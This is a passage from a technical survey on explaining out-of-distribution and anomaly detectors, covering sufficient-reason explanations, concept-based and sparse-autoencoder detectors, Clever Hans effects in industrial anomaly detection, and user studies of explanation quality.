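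For individual predictions, the looser definition can make the problem harder, because fixing another feature may now lower the probability of the predicted label. Consider a majority vote among three features, each of which is on half the time, and the input (1, 1, 0), which gets the label 1. With nothing fixed, a random input gets that label 50% of the time. Fixing the third feature at 0 lowers this to 25%. Freeing features one at a time therefore no longer reliably finds a minimal reason, and finding one is NP-hard even for a decision tree. The 2026 paper shows that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reason for an individual prediction that is even within a bounded factor of the smallest.

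Explanations of a model's overall behaviour are easier to find. They use the probability averaged over all the inputs someone might want to explain, and fixing another feature never lowers this average. In the majority vote, fixing one feature at whatever value each input has raises the average from 50% to 62.5%. When a fixed dataset is used in place of the distribution, an algorithm can find a minimal set of features in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. It can also find a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. Such a set shows which features the model generally depends on, which may help an assessor, but it does not explain an individual patient's diagnosis.

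Using a dataset can also make strict explanations of individual predictions easier to compute. If a hospital counts only its 10,000 recorded patients as possible inputs, an algorithm can find the smallest change by comparing x with every patient who has a different label. For each of those patients, a sufficient reason only has to include at least one feature on which x differs. Finding the smallest such set of features is still NP-complete, but no longer Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which is harder. However, the next patient may have a combination of features the hospital has never recorded, and the explanation may be false for that patient.

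### The length of an explanation as a detector score

Wu and colleagues also tried using explanations to detect OOD inputs. They took a network trained on handwritten digits and gave it 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 images and 300 traffic signs, all in greyscale and the same size. The number of pixels in the explanation separated digits from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 93%, and from traffic signs with an AUROC of 98%. MSP had a lower AUROC in both cases.

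This was an easy test, because photographs and traffic signs look nothing like handwritten digits. The score is also slow to compute. An explanation for a digit took 42 seconds on average, while MSP needs only one run of the network.

Explanation length may also share some of MSP's weaknesses. In a test with a different network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for digits the network classified correctly and 399 for those it got wrong. An explanation tends to be long when small changes to a few pixels could alter the label, which is most likely near the boundary between two classes. If the network confidently labels an elephant "giraffe" and no small change can alter that label, the explanation is empty, so its length can't be used to detect the error.

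## Explaining the detector's own decisions

People who review rejected images would usually rather be told that a picture lacks a dog's face than be given a list of 500 pixels. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) explains a detector's decisions in terms of concepts, which are directions in the classifier's feature space that ideally match something people can recognise, such as fur or waves. Unlike a sufficient reason, such an explanation only approximates the detector, so one has to test how closely the two agree.

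### Rebuilding the detector from concepts

The method splits the classifier at an inner layer. The first part turns an image x into features φ(x), and the second part, h, turns those features into label probabilities. The features form a grid, with a long list of numbers at each position. The method then works as follows:

1. Compare the list at each position with m concept vectors, where m is much smaller than the length of the list. This gives m concept scores per position.
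2. Use a neural network, g, to rebuild the original features from the concept scores alone.
3. Feed the rebuilt features into h, and compute the detector's score from the result.

If the classifier and the detector behave as they did before, the concept scores must contain the information that both need. Choi and colleagues measure this for the detector with

detection completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt features − 0.5) / (AUROC with original features − 0.5)

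where g is the network that gives the highest AUROC. If the original detector has an AUROC of 90% and the rebuilt one 80%, completeness is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Classification completeness is the same ratio for accuracy, with the accuracy of random guessing subtracted instead of 0.5.

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and still score many individual images differently. Choi and colleagues therefore train the concepts with a penalty on the difference between the original and rebuilt scores for each image. The completeness ratio also means little for a poor detector. If the original AUROC is 52% and the rebuilt one is 51%, completeness is 0.5, although both detectors barely beat chance.

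A second measure, separability, checks whether accepted and rejected images have clearly different concept scores. For each concept, it takes the strongest score anywhere in the image. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average scores of accepted and rejected images, and let the matrix W record how much the scores vary within the two groups. Then

separability = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ W⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

This measure has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, so a gap between the averages counts for more when the scores vary little within each group. The groups are based on the detector's decisions rather than the images' true sources, because the aim is to explain the detector even when it is wrong.

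### Concepts that explain only the classifier

Choi and colleagues tested the method on an Inception-V3 network that sorts photographs into 50 kinds of animal with 92% accuracy. They compared it with an earlier method that learns concepts for the classifier alone. The table gives results with pictures of places as the OOD data.

| Detector | Classification completeness, classifier's concepts | Detection completeness, classifier's concepts | Detection completeness, concepts learned for both |
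|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.977 | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| Energy | 0.977 | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.990 | 0.715 | 0.961 |

Concepts that preserve nearly all of the classifier's accuracy can still lose a third of the energy detector's advantage over guessing. This is probably because the label depends only on which logit is largest, while the energy score also depends on the overall size of the logits. Features rebuilt from the concepts can keep the logits in the right order but change their size.

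Concepts learned for both the classifier and the detector also explained the classifier slightly better than concepts learned for the classifier alone. In one comparison, the joint method found 100 distinct concepts and the earlier method found 44. For images labelled "collie", the earlier method's top two concepts were generic features of dogs, while the joint method's were more specific to collies.

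The joint concepts also had higher separability, which Choi and colleagues report as an improvement over a baseline (2.756 for MSP). By their definition, the baseline should score zero against itself, but their table lists it at 0.694, so it is safer to treat the values as a ranking than as exact multiples.

### Dolphins and collies

To explain single decisions, Choi and colleagues average the concept scores of normal images that the classifier gives a particular label. They then compare the scores of a new image with the same label to these averages. They rank the concepts by Shapley value, which is the average gain in detection completeness from adding a concept, across all possible orders of adding the concepts.

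For images labelled "dolphin", two key concepts for the energy detector were "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". It accepted images whose concept scores resembled the dolphin profile and rejected those with very different scores.

The profiles can also help explain mistakes. The detector wrongly accepted one picture from the places dataset that the classifier had labelled "collie". The picture showed fur and scored as high for "furry dog skin" as ordinary collies do, and Choi and colleagues regard the mistake as understandable. In another case, the detector rejected a horse that the classifier had labelled "collie". This counts as a false alarm because horses are among the known classes, but an operator would probably be glad the detector stopped a wrong answer. Choi and colleagues found that such detection errors most often start with the classifier. They suggest adding more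 varied horses to the training data, such as ones with black and white hair.

In the dolphin example, sea water is a sensible clue, but a detector that relies on it might accept an unfamiliar sea animal or reject a dolphin in an indoor pool. Choi and colleagues did not test this by changing the background. Their method also needs example OOD images to learn the concepts, and they used everyday photographs. Concepts that distinguish animals from everyday scenes may not help detect other novel inputs.

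### Detectors that use concepts directly

Two methods from 2026 compute the detector's score from concepts, so they don't need to rebuild an existing detector. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each input's features from a few directions out of many, much as K-SVD does in the landing study.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained autoencoders on several layers of an ImageNet classifier. Their detector, SAID, compares an image's active directions with the average for its predicted class. They used GPT-5.5 to name a direction by describing what the images that activated it most strongly had in common, and then to judge whether the names fitted new images. The names fitted normal images more often than OOD ones, with the largest gap in the later layers. Karmacharya and colleagues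 caution that a mismatch in a late layer may have begun in an earlier one. Because GPT-5.5 both chose and judged the names, an independent judge would make the test stronger.

On a vision transformer, SAID averaged 92.4% AUROC over eight OOD datasets, while the best of seven other detectors averaged 89.4%. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, SAID missed 3.5% of handwritten digits and 83.8% of SSB-Hard, a set of novel classes that resemble those in ImageNet. Its concepts had readable names for both datasets. A plausible concept therefore does not show that the detector will catch the next novel input, because that input may activate the same concepts as a familiar one.

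*When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPS, a detector for medical images. CAPS combines the 20 main concepts of the predicted class into one direction and adds a small step in that direction to the image's features. If the class's logit changes a lot, CAPS rejects the image. Those concepts should already be strongly present in a normal image, so adding more of them should make little difference.

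On retinal scans, CAPS had an AUROC of 93.7%, compared with 90.2% for Mahalanobis. On tissue slides it reached 95.3%, and the best alternative reached 94.7%. On images of the digestive tract it reached only 79.6%, below Mahalanobis at 84.1%. Chhetri and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of 800 images per class, which may be too few to learn good concepts.

They also showed a clinical expert groups of images that strongly activated the same concept, along with an OOD image that the classifier confidently gave the same label. The expert did not know which image was OOD, but recognised shared features such as the opening of the appendix and picked out the OOD image. This is good evidence that some of the concepts have a medical meaning. The test does not show how often OOD images lack these concepts, because the researchers chose OOD images that barely activated them.

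### Right for the wrong reasons

High detection completeness shows that the concept scores contain enough information to rebuild the detector's behaviour, but not that the detector uses the concepts in the way their names suggest. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the same limit for reconstructions of a network's activity. It compares a successful reconstruction to the correct answers of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, since neither shows how the result came about. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because it had been responding to small changes in the questioner's posture.

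*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) looks for similar behaviour in anomaly detectors. Factories train these detectors on images of good products, then use them to find defective ones. The detectors work without a classifier, and a high anomaly score means that an image looks strange.

The researchers explained the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the anomaly score and divides it among the inputs to the last step, according to how much each contributed. It then repeats the division one layer further back until every pixel has a share. For example, if unit k adds up inputs aⱼ multiplied by weights wⱼₖ and has relevance Rₖ, input j receives

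Rₖ × aⱼwⱼₖ / (a₁w₁ₖ + a₂w₂ₖ + …)

An important advantage over occlusion is that the method does not have to run the detector on altered images, which may be unfamiliar themselves.

The MVTec dataset of industrial products marks the exact pixels of each defect. The researchers compared these with the pixels that received the most relevance and defined a Clever Hans score as the detection AUROC minus the cosine similarity between the two. The similarity is 100% if the relevance follows the marked defect exactly and 0 if they do not overlap. The table lists the similarities in per cent, calculated from the published AUROCs and Clever Hans scores.

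| Detector | Product | AUROC | Match with the defect | What the detector relied on in an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density model | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | The grain, far more than the small holes |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | Fine detail at the edge, not the dirt in the centre |
| Deep one-class network | Zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | The border of the fabric, not the open zipper |

The match can be low even when the detector used the right pixels. If all the relevance falls evenly on one twenty-fifth of a marked defect, the match is only 20%, even though all of those pixels are part of the defect. The examples in the last column are therefore stronger evidence than the scores alone.

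Kauffmann and colleagues trace these errors to the design of the detectors. The density model compares whole images, which in high dimensions comes close to measuring the distance from the average image. Wood grain differs from the average almost everywhere, so it outweighs a few small holes. An autoencoder flags images it cannot reproduce accurately, but it may reproduce a large patch of dirt more easily than the fine edge of a bottle. The deep network's features may not capture every kind of product fault. More training data of the same kind would not fix these weaknesses. Averaging the three detectors' scores reduced the mean Clever Hans score, but the deep network alone had a higher AUROC than the combination.

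### A better image that hides the defect

A later paper tested what happens when a misleading clue disappears. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a simple detector called D2Neighbors, whose anomaly score is a smoothed version of the squared distance to the nearest training image:

o(x) ≈ minⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²

Here uⱼ is the j-th training image, and the distance is the sum of squared differences between pixels. On five MVTec products (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and pieces of wood), the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall for finding defects, was 0.92.

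Relevance propagation attributed most of the anomaly score to the real defects, but a noticeable part to the background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues added a step that splits the image into coarse and fine patterns and then recombines them. This leaves the score unchanged but lets relevance propagation assign shares of it to the patterns as well as the pixels. The background's contribution came mostly from the finest patterns, or high frequencies.

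They then changed how the system shrinks its photographs. The original method picks individual pixels from the large image, which leaves sharp, irregular detail. The new one smooths neighbouring pixels together and gives a better picture. With the new method, D2Neighbors' F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

Suppose, for example, that a defect changes one pixel by 0.5, and fine irregularities change each of 100 background pixels by 0.05. The defect and the background each add 0.25 to the squared distance, which is the detector's score. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector flags the defective product, which scores 0.5, and accepts a good one with the same irregularities, which scores 0.25. If smoothing removes the irregularities, the defective product scores only 0.25, and the detector accepts it too.

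Good products also get lower scores after the change, so false alarms should become rarer. An operator who monitored only the false alarm rate might think the detector had improved. Checking whether conformal p-values remain evenly spread should reveal the change. In the simplified example, a new threshold of 0.1 would also solve the problem, because good products now score zero.

The proposed fix is to blur every image slightly before it goes to the detector. The table gives the average F1 scores for the five products.

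| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| D2Neighbors with absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors with fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 |

PatchCore, a more advanced detector, still lost seven points. It compares small patches of the image with the training data in the feature space of a pretrained network, and scores the image by the patch that differs most.

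The last two rows fit the explanation. In the small example, the background contributes ten times as much as the defect if the detector adds up absolute differences, but only 1% as much if it adds up their fourth powers. The new resizing hurt the version with absolute differences most, and it hurt the version with fourth powers less than it hurt the original.

The repair is good evidence that the explanation identified a real cause. However, the researchers tested the repair against the same change in resizing that had exposed the problem, and on products for which D2Neighbors already worked well. Blurring might also hide a defect that consists only of fine detail, such as a hairline scratch.

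Features from a large pretrained network can cause similar problems. Kauffmann and colleagues examined PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and captions, and found that it treated two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because both contained printed text. A classifier built on its features had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% overall, but its false-positive rate was 40% on the X-rays from a more varied source. A nearest-neighbour detector that used these features might likewise classify a scan as in-distribution because of its printed text.

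### Interactions between parts of an image

*A Unified Interpretation of Training-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cheng, Jiang and Li, 2025) examines why certain ways of training a classifier make OOD inputs easier to detect. It proposes an explanation based on how the network combines different parts of an image.

Let v(T) be the network's confidence in a label, measured in log-odds, when only the parts in T are visible and average values replace the rest. The interaction of a set of parts S is

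I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

For two parts, the interaction equals v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither). Suppose the log-odds of "dog" are 3 when both halves of an ear are visible, 1 with only the first half, 0.5 with only the second and 0.2 with neither. The interaction is then 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, the effect that depends on seeing both halves together. The order of an interaction is the number of parts in S.

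Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary training with four methods that improve OOD detection: CSI, LogitNorm, T2FNorm and DAL. Although the methods rest on different ideas, they all strengthened interactions among more than three quarters of an image's parts, relative to interactions among fewer than a quarter. A complex combination of parts is more likely to be specific to a known class than a small patch of blue sky, which can appear in both normal and OOD images.

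The researchers tested whether complex interactions matter by training networks with a penalty on them. AUROC fell by 15 to 27 percentage points across three networks and two training datasets. Penalizing simple interactions had a much smaller effect, from a gain of about one point to a loss of three. The penalty on complex interactions may also have weakened the features that the networks use to classify, so the drop cannot be attributed to the reduction in complex interactions alone.

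The interactions also help explain why near-OOD images are hard to detect, since their interaction patterns are more like those of normal images. All four training methods reduced this similarity. However, like occlusion, the measurements rely on the network's response to unfamiliar pictures, and the experiments covered only ResNet-type networks. The measurements also explain why a training method works in general, not why the detector rejected a particular scan.

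### What helps a person judge a rejection

Several methods aim to give the reviewer a more direct explanation. Fernandes and Rocha list earlier work that includes "even if" explanations, which describe changes that would still leave the input rejected. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) proposes scoring an input by its average distance from examples that the classifier would label differently. An input close to many other classes gets a low score and is rejected. The reviewer can then look at the examples already used in the calculation, so the explanation needs no extra computation. On CIFAR-100, the method had an average AUROC of 97.1% over four OOD datasets but missed 35% of the images from one of them. The paper illustrates the explanations with a case study on handwritten digits.

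Choi and colleagues call a user study the ultimate test of an explanation, but they did not run one. They point out that such a study would be harder for a detector than for a classifier. People can guess which features should identify a dolphin, but they can learn little about the whole range of normal images from a few examples.

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind for product inspection. Its detector, CONVAD, predicts concepts such as "hole" or "uneven tone", then uses them to decide whether the product is defective. The study compared CONVAD with two detectors that use a language model to describe defects. The 32 participants saw the decision and explanation for each image, then said whether the decision seemed correct and whether the explanation helped, giving 582 responses in total.

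An explanation counted as effective if the participant found it at least partly helpful and judged the decision correctly. It counted as misleading if the participant found it helpful but judged the decision wrongly. The figures are percentages of all responses for each detector.

| Detector | At least partly helpful | Effective | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyGPT | 55.8 | 33.2 | 18.4 |
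| Anomaly-OV | 81.7 | 60.7 | 11.7 |
| CONVAD | 84.2 | 73.5 | 3.1 |

Participants found Anomaly-OV's explanations helpful almost as often as CONVAD's, but about one in seven of those helpful explanations accompanied a wrong judgement, compared with one in 27 for CONVAD. Asking participants only whether they liked the explanations would have hidden most of this difference. The results depend on how often each detector was wrong, so they do not measure the quality of the explanations alone. CONVAD also has a second component that compares image features without using concepts. This component determined the final decision for roughly one image in ten, so the list of concepts was not the reason for those decisions.

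A detector can accept an input even when the explanation of the classifier's answer is poor. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) found that standard rejection methods did about as well as guessing at identifying explanations that people had judged poor. A method trained on people's judgements did better.

CONVAD's results on metal nuts show how a sensible set of concepts can fail on new defects. In one test, Stropeni and colleagues had no real defects for training, so they used an image generator to add scratches, bends and other faults to pictures of good nuts. The detector clearly separated these artificial defects from the good nuts, but most real defects produced concept scores like those of good nuts, and the AUROC on real images was only 66%. Adding one real example of each defect type to the training data raised it to 84%.
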